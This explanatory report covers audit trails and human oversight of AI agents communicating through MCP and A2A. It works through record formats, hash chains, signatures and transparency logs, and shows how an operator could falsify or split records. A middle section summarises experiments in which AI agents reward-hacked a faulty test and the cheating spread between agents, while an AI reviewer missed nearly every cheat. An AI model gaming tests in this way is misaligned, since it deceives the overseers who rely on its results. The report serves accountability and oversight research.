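# Audit trails and human control planes for AI agent communication, and whether open protocols can enforce them

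## How AI agents exchange messages and who writes the standards

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as calling a tool or giving a task to another agent. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and controls the computer it runs on. Since 2024, technology companies have published open standards that let the agents of different operators work together. The two most relevant to this report are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to reach tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which agents use to find one another and delegate tasks. An open ecosystem has grown up around these standards, in which many independent operators run agents, anyone can modify the software, and no single body decides who can join.

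The two main tools for overseeing this traffic are audit trails and control planes. An audit trail is an ordered set of records that people can use later to reconstruct what the agents did. A control plane is the system people use to set rules for agents, see their activity, and grant, refuse or withdraw permission. A firm that runs every agent on its own machines can build both on its own. Oversight is harder when a task crosses several firms, because each firm controls only its own part.

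### A purchase that crosses three operators

An employee of firm A needs 300 water pumps in Hamburg by 1 March and tells the firm's AI purchasing agent to get a price. The purchasing agent asks firm B's supplier agent for a quote. B's agent runs on open-source software that B has modified. To price the delivery, it uses another agent that it found online. Nobody at A or B knows who that agent's operator, C, is. C's agent then reserves cargo space by calling a freight company's booking tool through MCP. The sequence from the employee through each agent to the booking is a delegation chain.

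Before it asks B's agent for anything, A's agent fetches B's agent card, a small file that B writes and keeps at a fixed location on its web domain. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes the card as a manifest of who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. *Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference for the protocol's data objects, marks the agent's name, description, version and skills as required, but not the organisation behind the agent or a cryptographic signature. C can therefore stay unknown, because a card is valid even if it doesn't name the agent's operator.

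The exchange between A and B then runs as follows.

1. A's agent sends a message asking for the quote. The message has an ID, a role that shows which side sent it, and one or more parts, which can hold text, a file, a link or structured data.
2. B's agent either answers at once with a message of its own or opens a task, the protocol's unit of work. B's server gives the task its ID.
3. The task moves from "submitted" to "working". If B's agent lacks a detail, such as the delivery address, it sets the task to "input required" and waits for A's agent to supply it. A similar state, "auth required", means that someone has to authenticate first.
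4. The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. "Rejected" means that B's agent declined the work. If the task succeeds, B's agent returns an artifact, the protocol's word for a result, which here is the quote.

A's agent can follow the task by checking its state at intervals, keeping a connection open, or registering an address to which B's server sends updates. It can also ask B's agent to cancel the task. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* does not guarantee that this will work, since the task may already have finished or reached a stage at which B's agent does not support cancellation.

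A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. A's agent gets a card, a task ID and a series of states, but never sees the tools, memory, model or plan of B's agent. Competing firms would be unlikely to connect their agents on other terms. But this opacity also limits oversight, because A's agent sees the same "working" state whether B's agent is checking its own price list or handing part of the job to an unknown third party.

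When B's agent hands over the shipping, it starts a second A2A exchange, this time as the one making the request. C's server opens a new task with a new ID. B's agent can refer to A's task in the message's optional field for related task IDs. If it leaves that field empty, nothing that A2A requires in the second exchange links it to the first.

### The tool call at the end of the chain

MCP covers the last step, in which C's agent uses a tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes the sequence. The agent's software sends a `tools/list` request to the freight company's server, and the server returns each tool's name, description and inputs. C's model picks the booking tool. The software then sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, such as the port, date and volume. The server runs the tool and returns a result, with a flag if something went wrong. The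 server can also request more input first, such as confirmation of the price, and C's software then repeats the call with the answer attached.

Since the version of 28 July 2026, MCP has been stateless, so each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), every request carries the protocol version and the calling software's capabilities. The caller's name is optional, and MCP does not verify it. The freight company can require a login to identify the account that made the booking, but it still does not learn from MCP whom C's agent was acting for, or that firm A exists.

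In an MCP tool call, an agent names one operation and fills in inputs that the server has declared in advance, while in an A2A delegation, an agent hands over a piece of work and the receiving agent decides how to do it. The A2A Protocol's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), calls MCP the vertical layer, which connects an agent to its tools, and A2A the horizontal layer, which connects peer agents. The same program often uses both, as C's does.

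Each party therefore sees a different slice of the purchase:

| Messages | Firm A | Firm B | Operator C | Freight company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's request, B's questions, the quote | Sees them | Sees them | Only what B's agent passes on | Does not see them |
| B's shipping request and C's answer | Only what B's agent reports | Sees them | Sees them | Does not see them |
| The booking call and its result | Only what reaches it through B | Only what C's agent reports | Sees them | Sees them |

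The freight company sees little of the exchange by design. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the full conversation history stays with the host, the application that contains the agent, according to the protocol's architecture notes. The employee at A, who started the exchange, may see only a total with a line for shipping. To find out how that charge arose, the employee would need B's records and then C's, and would first have to learn that C was involved.

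### How a standard gives instructions

Both specifications state their rules in a fixed vocabulary from RFC 2119, a 1997 document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards.

- MUST marks an absolute requirement. An MCP server MUST reject a request that lacks the protocol version.
- SHOULD marks a recommendation from which a developer may depart for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. For MCP tool calls, there SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can deny them.
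- MAY marks a free choice. An A2A agent MAY answer with a plain message instead of opening a task.

Developers can also add functions through extensions outside the core specification. An A2A agent lists the extensions it supports on its card and can mark any of them as required. Only clients that deal with that agent must then understand and comply with the required extensions.

Nobody has to adopt a published standard, and even a MUST binds only developers who want their software to conform. The A2A project's Apache License 2.0 lets anyone copy and change its work, so B can remove a required step from its copy of the software and still exchange messages with A, as long as the messages have the right form. The other side can check for some omissions. For example, a server can refuse a request that has no version number. But A cannot see whether B has skipped a step inside its own machines.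 Model Context Protocol (2025) states that MCP "cannot enforce" its own rules on consent and privacy at the protocol level.

### Who maintains MCP and A2A

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in 2024. Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for open-source projects. Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined as founding organisations. In August 2025, IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A. The A2A project froze version 1.0, its first stable specification, on 12 March 2026. On 17 August 2026 it moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which operates under the Linux Foundation and also hosts MCP.

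Adoption has been quick. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A in April 2026, up from just over 50 a year earlier, and that Microsoft and AWS had built it into their cloud platforms. In July, the Model Context Protocol's main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Support and download counts are weak evidence of use, and they don't show how many firms let their agents deal with unknown parties.

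These bodies govern texts and shared code, so an operator can put an agent card on a website and start accepting tasks without permission from the Agentic AI Foundation, as C did. Other standards may follow. In the IETF blog post *Agentic AI communications* (January 2026), an organiser of an IETF meeting on the subject argued that traffic between agents, and between agents and tools, needs common standards because it often crosses from one organisation to another. The post listed keeping humans in the loop among the open questions. The group was still drafting a charter at that time.

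### Why people want to oversee traffic between agents

Part of the reason is commercial. If C's agent books the wrong ship, somebody has to establish who authorised the booking and who pays for it. Scale makes this harder. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that there could plausibly come to be more interaction between agents than interaction involving people, while existing institutions assume that oversight at human speed is enough.

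There is also experimental evidence that agents that behave well alone can behave badly once they read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade code written to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents failed the faulty test or reported it, while cheating agents deliberately wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

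When agents built on the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, with each entry labelled accepted or rejected by an automatic check. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid ran a follow-up experiment and found the cause in a single line of the instructions for teams, under which a program counted as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Once the file contained a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of agents who saw only honest work.

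Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then found the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, 59 cheated too. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

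The result does not hold for every model or every situation. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The agents also worked in a research setup rather than for separate firms trading through A2A, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen between A, B and C. The experiments do show that the same model, under the same rule, can act very differently depending on what other agents have shown it. Tests of each agent on its own would have missed this, so an investigator would have needed the messages to find it.

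The timing of warnings also mattered. When an honest agent posted a message in the team chat naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat in the file carried no label. If the automatic check had already marked the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same message. A person overseeing such a team would have had to step in before the check marked the cheat as accepted.

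## What an audit record must contain

An audit trail keeps records that show which agent did what, when, for whom and under which permission. Suppose the ship that C's agent booked for the water pumps reaches Hamburg on 8 March, a week after the deadline. Firm A wants to know who chose that ship, whether anyone had permission to book it, and who must pay for the delay. The computers at A, B and C probably hold plenty of data about the purchase, but developers usually collect such data for other purposes.

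### Traces, debugging logs and live monitoring

A trace follows one request through several systems. The software that starts the request attaches an identifier, and each system passes the identifier on and stores its own timing data under it. A widely used format is *Trace Context* (2021), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) recommendation that MCP adopted in July 2026. W3C says the format is meant to help developers find the causes of problems in applications made up of many services.

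If A, B and C all pass on the same identifier, an investigator can pick out their records of the pump purchase from millions of others. The identifier only links records, so it does not show who requested or approved the purchase, and if C kept no record, the investigator will find nothing from C.

*Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026), a guide to the July version of MCP, separates trace context from the audit trail. Tracing systems typically keep only a sample of requests, delete them after a short time, and store timing and structure instead of a full account. A sample is enough to find a slow server, because slow requests recur, but a system that keeps one request in a hundred will most likely have discarded the one request behind a disputed booking. Nwodo and Garg recommend that every system write a durable record of each request and include the trace identifier. A gateway,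 a server that checks traffic on its way to a tool, should also record the calls it blocks, because the tool never receives them and cannot record them itself.

Debugging logs last longer but often lack the facts that matter in a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which user's request authorised the recipient or which policy allowed it. Similarly, C's log may show that the call to the booking tool succeeded. That is enough for C's programmers, but A needs to know whether anyone saw the arrival date before the agent committed to it.

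Live monitoring means watching agents while they work. Unlike an audit trail, it can stop a bad booking, but it may not leave a record for A to examine in March.

An audit record must also preserve the order of events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) treats harm as the result of a sequence of actions, which includes what the agent retrieved, which policy the software checked, which person it consulted, and where the command ran. Asking for a quote, looking for a shipper and reserving cargo space are all ordinary steps, but the deadline may have been lost between two of them. An investigator could see this only if the record contained both steps in order.

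Even a detailed trace may be poor evidence if its holder can edit it. For the booking, the holder is C, which may have to pay for the delay and so may have a reason to change the trace. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of tracing methods for agents, found that the descriptions of the systems it reviewed did not mention protection against later changes to traces.

### Five conditions for a verdict

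Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, start from what an auditor has to deliver and work back to what the record must contain. They use "accountability" for the ability to determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. "Auditability" is the property of a system that makes this possible, and "auditing" is the work of doing it. They write the auditor's verdict as

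V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it happened, and ν (nu) is the judgment, either "comply" or "violate", under a stated rule. The symbol r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ (sigma) is the record's protection against later changes. Each part depends on a separate condition.

| Part | Condition | The auditor's question | Main measures |
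|---|---|---|---|
| s | Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions on record; share of the necessary fields kept for each |
| c | Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases on record; amount of the run that is missing |
| ν | Policy checkability | Did it break a rule? | Share of rules that the record can settle |
| r | Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
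| σ | Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | A four-level scale from no protection to digital signatures |

Suppose A, B and C have kept complete records, and A requires an employee to approve every booking before an agent makes it. Removing one field at a time then shows what each condition contributes.

If the record omits the arguments of the booking call, it shows that C's agent called the tool but not which date the agent entered, so nobody can tell whether the agent asked for a late ship or the freight company assigned one. For this reason, Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability in two ways. A log that lists every call but omits the arguments and results scores 100% for coverage and close to zero for the fields it keeps.

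The next field to remove is the label that marks an attempt as a retry. Perhaps C's agent first tried to book a ship arriving on 27 February, a spending limit at C blocked it, and the agent then chose a cheaper and later ship. If the record omits the blocked attempt and the retry, the late booking looks like a free choice. Here too one measure is not enough. A record that lacks one phase in ten scores 90% whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, so a second measure counts what is missing. Neither measure can distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Nian and colleagues leave that problem open, though they suggest that explicitly marking the start and end of each phase may help.

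If the approver's identity is missing, A cannot check whether the booking followed its own rule, because the remaining fields are consistent with either proper approval or no approval at all.

Tracing responsibility depends on the task ID that ties the booking to B's request. Without it, B still has a record of asking C for shipping, and C has a record of a booking, but if C served several customers that day, nobody can show which request the booking was for. The full chain runs from C's agent through B's agent and A's agent to the employee. Nian and colleagues count only the unbroken part that starts with the agent that acted, so the recovered chain shrinks from four members to one.

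The other four conditions all depend on the last, which is protection against changes, such as a signature. Without it, every other field would read the same, but C could have altered the arrival date after A complained.

A run counts as auditable if each of the main measures reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. Nian and colleagues give no method for choosing the thresholds, and a level that suits a pump order might be far too low for bank transfers. They argue that candidates for a sixth condition either fall under the five or, like privacy, limit how people may collect evidence, but they do not formally prove that the list is complete.

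### How one missing field can defeat many rules

The framework covers structural rules, which a program can check by comparing fields, such as "An employee must approve every booking first." A rule like "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" is not structural, because someone has to interpret the text. Checking a structural rule against a record gives one of three results: comply, violate or undecidable (⊥), which means the record lacks the information needed for an answer.

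Nian and colleagues state the consequence as a proposition. Let π be a rule, F the set of fields needed to check it, and L the record. If any field in F is missing from L's entries for every step relevant to the rule, including the approval as well as the booking, then π(L) = ⊥. This means the rule cannot be decided from L, because a decision requires all of F to be recovered from those entries.

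They concede that this is not a deep result, but it has a large practical effect. To check its approval rule, A needs to know who approved, what they approved, when they approved it and when the booking took place. If the record format has no field for the approver, A can't check the rule, however many bookings are logged. Nor can it check any other rule about approvers, such as who may approve, up to what amount, and whether people may approve their own requests. If 6 of A's 20 rules depend on that field, A can use the record to check at most 14 of them. Developers choose the fields when they design the format, often long before anyone knows what the dispute will be about.

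The proposition is too strict for some rules with several parts. Suppose A's rule requires approval and also caps each booking at €5,000. A booking for €9,000 breaks the rule no matter who approved it, yet the formula returns "undecidable" if the approver is missing from the record. Splitting the rule in two avoids this problem, but an investigator still cannot recover a field that nobody stored and that no other surviving material reveals.

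### How far today's agents meet the conditions

Nian and colleagues support their argument with a scan of public code, a test of a program that checks tool calls before they run, and experiments on text whose logs are gone.

The scan used Agent Audit, a program that reads code and configuration files without running the agent, on six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. The program's rules look for problems such as untrusted input that reaches a dangerous operation, passwords left in files, and MCP settings that give a server too much access (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, *Agent Audit*, 2026). The scan produced 617 findings. The program rated 269 critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the AI model without checking it.

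A security finding marks a place in the code where something could go wrong, but it does not show that an attacker could reach that place in a running agent. On their own benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used Agent Audit to find 40 of 42 known flaws, with 6 false alarms. The tool did much worse in *AgentLens*, where Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own rival tool on two other agent programs. After manual checks, they confirmed none of Agent Audit's findings in Langflow and three in Aider. The false alarms included dummy keys in test files, which the scanner had reported as exposed credentials. Nian and colleagues separately scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, and got 680 raw findings, of which automatic sorting marked 615 as likely false alarms. The figure of 617 is therefore best read as a count of suspicious places in code.

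The scan did not measure how much anyone could reconstruct from the six projects' records, and Nian and colleagues present it only as indirect evidence. They argue that security is a precondition for auditability, since an agent with unchecked inputs cannot produce trustworthy records of its actions, and agents that do not authenticate one another leave it unclear who is responsible. This is plausible for some flaws, but an insecure agent might still send a full account of each call to a separate recorder, and securing an agent does not ensure that it keeps records.

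Aegis, a program by some of the same researchers, intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It extracts the text from each call's arguments, checks it for signs of risk, and applies the operator's rules to allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. It also writes a signed record of the decision. In a speed test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. An AI model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the delay would hardly be noticeable. Any time a person takes to decide would be additional.

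Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set chosen for the test and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). A fixed set of attacks cannot show how well Aegis would perform against attackers who study it first. The timing result weakens the objection that checking and recording every call would make agents too slow. However, Aegis's records identify only the session and the agent that made the call, not the full chain of delegation behind it. If C ran Aegis, A would have good evidence of the booking but still might not find the link to its own employee.

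The remaining experiments concern text that has lost its logs, for instance because someone pasted it into an email. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave each agent a secret key that slightly changes how likely its model is to pick each word. An auditor who holds all the keys slides a window along the finished text, scores each stretch against each key, and marks a boundary where the best match changes. In conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models work with) to the right agent. General-purpose language models given only the text stayed below 33%. Existing watermarking methods, adapted so that each agent had its own key, reached 74% to 84%, so giving each agent a key accounts for much of the benefit.

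Finding out which agent caused a failure was much harder. In a second test, the researchers deleted all the agents' names from transcripts of failed runs in which the responsible agent was already known. With the hidden signal, three methods identified the right agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% without it. Even with the names left in, the same methods were right only 33% to 54% of the time. An answer that is wrong in about three cases out of four may give an investigator a lead, but it would hardly justify A demanding money from C.

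The technique also needs every agent to add the signal while it writes, and it was not designed to withstand people who remove or forge the signal. It identifies which agent wrote each passage of text, so it could not restore the missing arguments of C's booking call or show whether anyone had approved the call.

All three tools come from overlapping groups of authors, who acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They tested each tool separately and only on open-source systems, and have not yet carried a complete audit of a deployed system through to a verdict. Their evidence supports the modest conclusion that recording actions as they happen has acceptable overhead, and that reconstructing them afterwards is a weak substitute.

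### One record format, field by field

The most detailed proposal for a common format is *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft from August 2026. It defines an audit record as a small structured text file (a JSON object) with twelve mandatory fields. The IETF lists it as an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and it is not an adopted standard. The August version expires in February 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

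Sharif's worked example is a payment agent that transfers £500. The trail has six records: the start of the session, a call to a sanctions-screening tool, the tool's reply, the decision to pay, the payment, and the end of the session. The decision to pay looks like this:

| Mandatory field | What it holds | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| `record_id` | A unique ID for the record | ID ending in 4 |
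| `timestamp` | When the event occurred | 29 March 2026, 14:00:00.310 UTC |
| `agent_id` | Which agent acted | Acme's payment bot |
| `agent_version` | Version of the agent's software | 2.1.0 |
| `session_id` | The run to which the record belongs | Same in all six records |
| `action_type` | One of seven kinds of event | Decision |
| `action_detail` | Facts specific to that kind of event | Approve, under payment policy 3.2 |
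| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | Success |
| `trust_level` | How well the agent's identity was verified, from L0 to L4 | L2 |
| `parent_record_id` | The preceding record | The sanctions tool's reply |
| `prev_hash` | A fingerprint of the preceding record, which exposes later changes | Fingerprint of that reply |
| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action | Before |

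No money had moved yet, so "success" here means that the agent had permission to make the payment. The next record covers the payment itself and contains the ID of this decision, so a reader can match the payment to its authorisation.

When an agent hands work to another agent, it writes a delegation entry that must contain the other agent's ID and trust level and a hash of the task description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and practically any change to the text produces a different code. The entry can also list constraints and a time limit. In the pump purchase, B's delegation entry would identify C's agent and could include "arrive by 1 March" as a constraint. If that constraint were missing, A would have a good reason to ask B to pay for the delay.

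An escalation entry records that an agent passed a matter to a person or to a system with more authority. It must name the recipient and give the reason, such as a policy that requires a human. If a person then steps in, the optional `human_override` field holds a pseudonym or role for that person, the explanation, and the action the agent would otherwise have taken, so an auditor can compare the agent's choice with the person's. However, the draft has no separate entry type for a simple "yes". A's approval rule depends on whether a person said yes, so developers would have to agree on where to record it.

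Measured against the five conditions, the format has two larger gaps. One is that it does not fully record the chain of responsibility. B's entry points forward to C's agent, but the draft defines no field in C's records for the person or firm that C's agent is acting for. Developers may add their own field, but other firms' software may not understand it. Nwodo and Garg's list of minimum fields includes the whole chain, from the user through each agent to the software that made the call, along with the trace identifier. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) address the same gap in another individual IETF draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. The summary of an earlier version calls for links between intent, delegation, authorisation and execution, and for agents to pass on audit context with the task.

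The other gap is intended to protect privacy. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the records and allows only their hashes. If C produces its booking request, A can check it against the hash, but if C has deleted the request, A can't recover the date from the hash. Developers may keep the raw data in a separate store with restricted access, and an audit of the booking would depend on that store. Nwodo and Garg would instead put the arguments in the record and redact the sensitive parts. Keeping everything is not a safe default, since *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that detailed logs can expose workers' actions, credentials and private records to people who do not need them.

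### Recording before and after the action

Sharif's March version did not require anyone to write a record before an action. Developers who built software from it pointed out this weakness. Suppose C's system books the ship and then writes "checked against policy, approved". It could write the same words if no check had taken place, or if someone ran the check afterwards and the booking happened to pass. A record written after the booking can show that it complied with the policy, but not that anything would have stopped a booking that did not comply.

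A record that can be shown to predate the booking is evidence that the decision came first. The August version therefore requires agents to record refusals and escalations in advance. For systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, it also requires an advance record of any action that changes something outside the system, moves money or delegates work to another agent. A second record then gives the result, because the advance record cannot show what happened next. For example, the ship may have been full, or the agent may have booked it despite a refusal.

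All this depends on knowing when the software wrote the record, and the `record_phase` field is only a label that the software sets itself. A false label breaks the draft's rules but looks the same as a true one. The `timestamp` field doesn't help because it gives the time of the event, not when the record was written. In Sharif's own example, the payment record is marked as written after the payment, but its timestamp is 890 milliseconds before the payment finished.

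A better test uses an optional field, which holds an outside time-stamping service's certificate that the record existed by a certain moment. If that moment is before the freight company received C's booking call, the decision came first. Sharif estimates that such a certificate takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, compared with about 2 milliseconds for hashing and signing, and recommends it only for agents at the higher trust levels.

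In *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, an internet draft from April, Emirdag (2026) instead relies on records made after the action and held by an independent party. Emirdag reasons that operators can change logs they control, so regulators, courts and insurers need evidence that does not depend on the operator's cooperation. Independent custody would make it harder for C to rewrite the arrival date after A had complained, but it would not by itself show that C had checked the date before booking.

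## How tampering and missing records can be detected

By the time firm A asks for C's records of the late booking, C may already have edited them. Cryptography can make a trail tamper-evident, so others can detect later changes even if they cannot prevent them.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each record contains a hash of the record before it. Sharif's draft format, which has a field for this, computes the value as

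prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N−1))))

JCS converts the previous record to one fixed form, so that differences in spacing or field order do not give two programs different results. SHA-256 turns that text into a 32-byte hash, which is written as 64 hex characters. The first record has no predecessor, so its field for this hash is empty.

Suppose C's trail of the booking has three records. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

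| Record | Content | `prev_hash` as first written | After C edits record 1 | After C repairs the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B asks for delivery by 1 March | none | none | none |
| 2 | C's agent books a ship arriving on 8 March | 7c1e | 7c1e | e35b |
| 3 | The freight company confirms | 4a90 | 4a90 | 91d2 |

After A complains, C changes "1 March" in record 1 to "10 March" so that the late shipment appears to match B's order. The hash of record 1 is now e35b, but record 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch at record 2.

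C can repair this by writing e35b into record 2, which changes that record's hash to 91d2, and then writing 91d2 into record 3. Record 3 is the last one, so the chain is consistent again. In Sharif's benchmarks, preparing and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds, so C could rewrite a million-record chain in about two minutes.

A hash chain therefore exposes accidental damage, and edits by someone who can reach only some of the records. It protects A against C only if someone outside C has kept a hash from the original chain. The last hash is enough, because it depends on every record before it. Sharif recommends storing this hash for each run in a separate append-only system. For stronger protection, the draft suggests that a third party, such as an auditor, keep a second copy of the whole trail and compare the two copies hourly or daily. C could still alter a record before any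 copy of it leaves C's machines.

### Signatures and outside timestamps

C can also sign each record with a private key that only C holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A company that stores C's logs could not alter a signed record unnoticed, because it cannot produce C's signature. Signatures also make it harder for C to change its account. If C gives A a signed record in February and a different signed version in March, A can show both to a court.

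But C can also rewrite the chain and sign the false version with valid signatures. If nobody outside C received a copy of the original, outsiders have nothing to compare the false version with.

Outside timestamps make it harder to rewrite the chain later. C sends the hash of a record to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record. If C did this for record 3 in February, the certificate also covers records 1 and 2, because record 3's hash depends on theirs. The rewritten chain has a different hash for record 3, and C cannot get a February certificate for that hash in March.

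However, C could have prepared two chains in February, one with each deadline, and obtained certificates for both. The service signs any hash it receives and cannot detect that the two chains conflict. In March, C could show A the more convenient chain with its valid certificate, and A would have no way to learn that the other existed.

### Transparency logs and Merkle trees

A transparency log makes it harder to hide a second version, because entries go into a shared, append-only list that outsiders can check. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates used to verify websites' identities. If a certificate authority issues one to an impostor, the site's real owner can find it in the log. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), an experimental IETF specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, notes that the same mechanism could log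 any kind of data.

These logs arrange their entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash above the bottom row combines the two below it. A tree with seven records, R0 to R6, looks like this:

```
                root
              /      \
         H0123        H456
         /   \        /   \
      H01     H23   H45    H6
      / \     / \   / \     |
    H0  H1  H2  H3 H4  H5   R6
    |   |   |   |  |   |
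    R0  R1  R2  R3 R4  R5
```

The log computes the hashes of single records and of pairs slightly differently:

H3 = HASH(0x00 || R3)

H23 = HASH(0x01 || H2 || H3)

|| means that the values are joined end to end. The different opening bytes stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a record. The left branch holds the largest power of two smaller than the total, here four of the seven records, and the same rule divides each branch further. The log's operator regularly signs a "tree head", which contains the number of records, the time and the root hash, which changes if any record changes.

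Suppose R3 is C's booking record. To prove that R3 is in the log, the operator sends A an inclusion proof containing the hashes H2, H01 and H456. A hashes its own copy of R3, combines the result with those three hashes to compute a root hash, and checks that it matches the log's root hash.

1. A hashes R3 to get H3.
2. A combines H2 with H3 to get H23.
3. A combines H01 with H23 to get H0123.
4. A combines H0123 with H456 and compares the result with the root in the signed tree head.

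If the two match, R3 is in the tree, because C could not find a different record that leads to the same root without breaking the hash function. A does not need to see any of the other six records. The proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, or log₂(n) rounded up for n records. That is 20 hashes for about a million records, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each, and 30 hashes for a billion.

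A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changing its older entries. Suppose A saved the signed tree head when the log held four records and its root was H0123. Once the log holds seven, the operator sends H456, and A checks that combining it with the saved H0123 gives the new root. If the operator had altered R1, the new tree would contain a different value in place of H0123, and A's result would not match the new root. The proof is longer if the old number of records was not a power of two. Going from three records to seven takes four hashes. H01 and H2 rebuild the old root, and H3 and H456 extend it to the new one. For a million records, the limit is 21 hashes.

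If C registered both of its February chains in one log, anyone could find both, but only by reading the log. Laurie and colleagues stress that logs do not detect bad certificates themselves, and that site owners or people acting for them have to monitor the entries. In the pump purchase, A would first have to learn that C exists and which log it uses.

Detection can also be delayed, because a Certificate Transparency log may answer a submission with a signed promise to add the entry within a set period. The log may also serve a tree head as old as that period, so an impostor could use a bad certificate for up to twice that period before anyone could find it in the log.

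### Logs that show different people different histories

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees and show B one in which the deadline was 1 March and A another in which it was 10 March. Each tree would only grow, and all its inclusion and consistency proofs would be valid. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this "split view" defeats their auditing mechanisms, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

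A and B can expose the split by comparing the tree heads they received. Two signed heads with the same number of records but different roots prove that the operator cheated. If the numbers differ, A and B can ask for a consistency proof between the two heads, which the operator cannot produce. Laurie and colleagues call this exchange "gossip" and leave its design to others. Sending each record to several independent logs also helps, since C would then need the cooperation of all their operators. None of this protects A if A sees only the tree head that C passes on and never compares it with anyone else's.

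### SCITT receipts and the AGTP-LOG draft

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, RFC 9943) extends Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. The architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), is mainly used to track where software comes from. But the log can record statements without interpreting their content, so those statements could also describe what an agent did.

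C would sign a statement such as "booked a ship arriving on 8 March" and send it to a SCITT transparency service. The service checks the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log, and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. C attaches the receipt to the statement, and A can check the receipt offline using the service's public key. The service must register a statement before it releases the receipt, so the statement is already in the log when C gets the receipt.

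The receipt proves that C made the statement and that the service logged it, but not that the statement is true. Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register false statements, or register some and withhold others. Entries may also appear in the log in a different order from the one in which C signed them, so the log alone may not show whether C's approval came before its booking. Birkholz and colleagues advise people not to accept a statement without a receipt from a service they trust. A can follow this advice for the statements C sends, but it does not help with those C withholds.

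Many people are trying to adapt SCITT to agents. In late November 2026, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed 39 related drafts, 19 of which mentioned AI or agents in their titles. The working group had adopted none of the 19, so there is no agreed receipt format for agents' actions yet.

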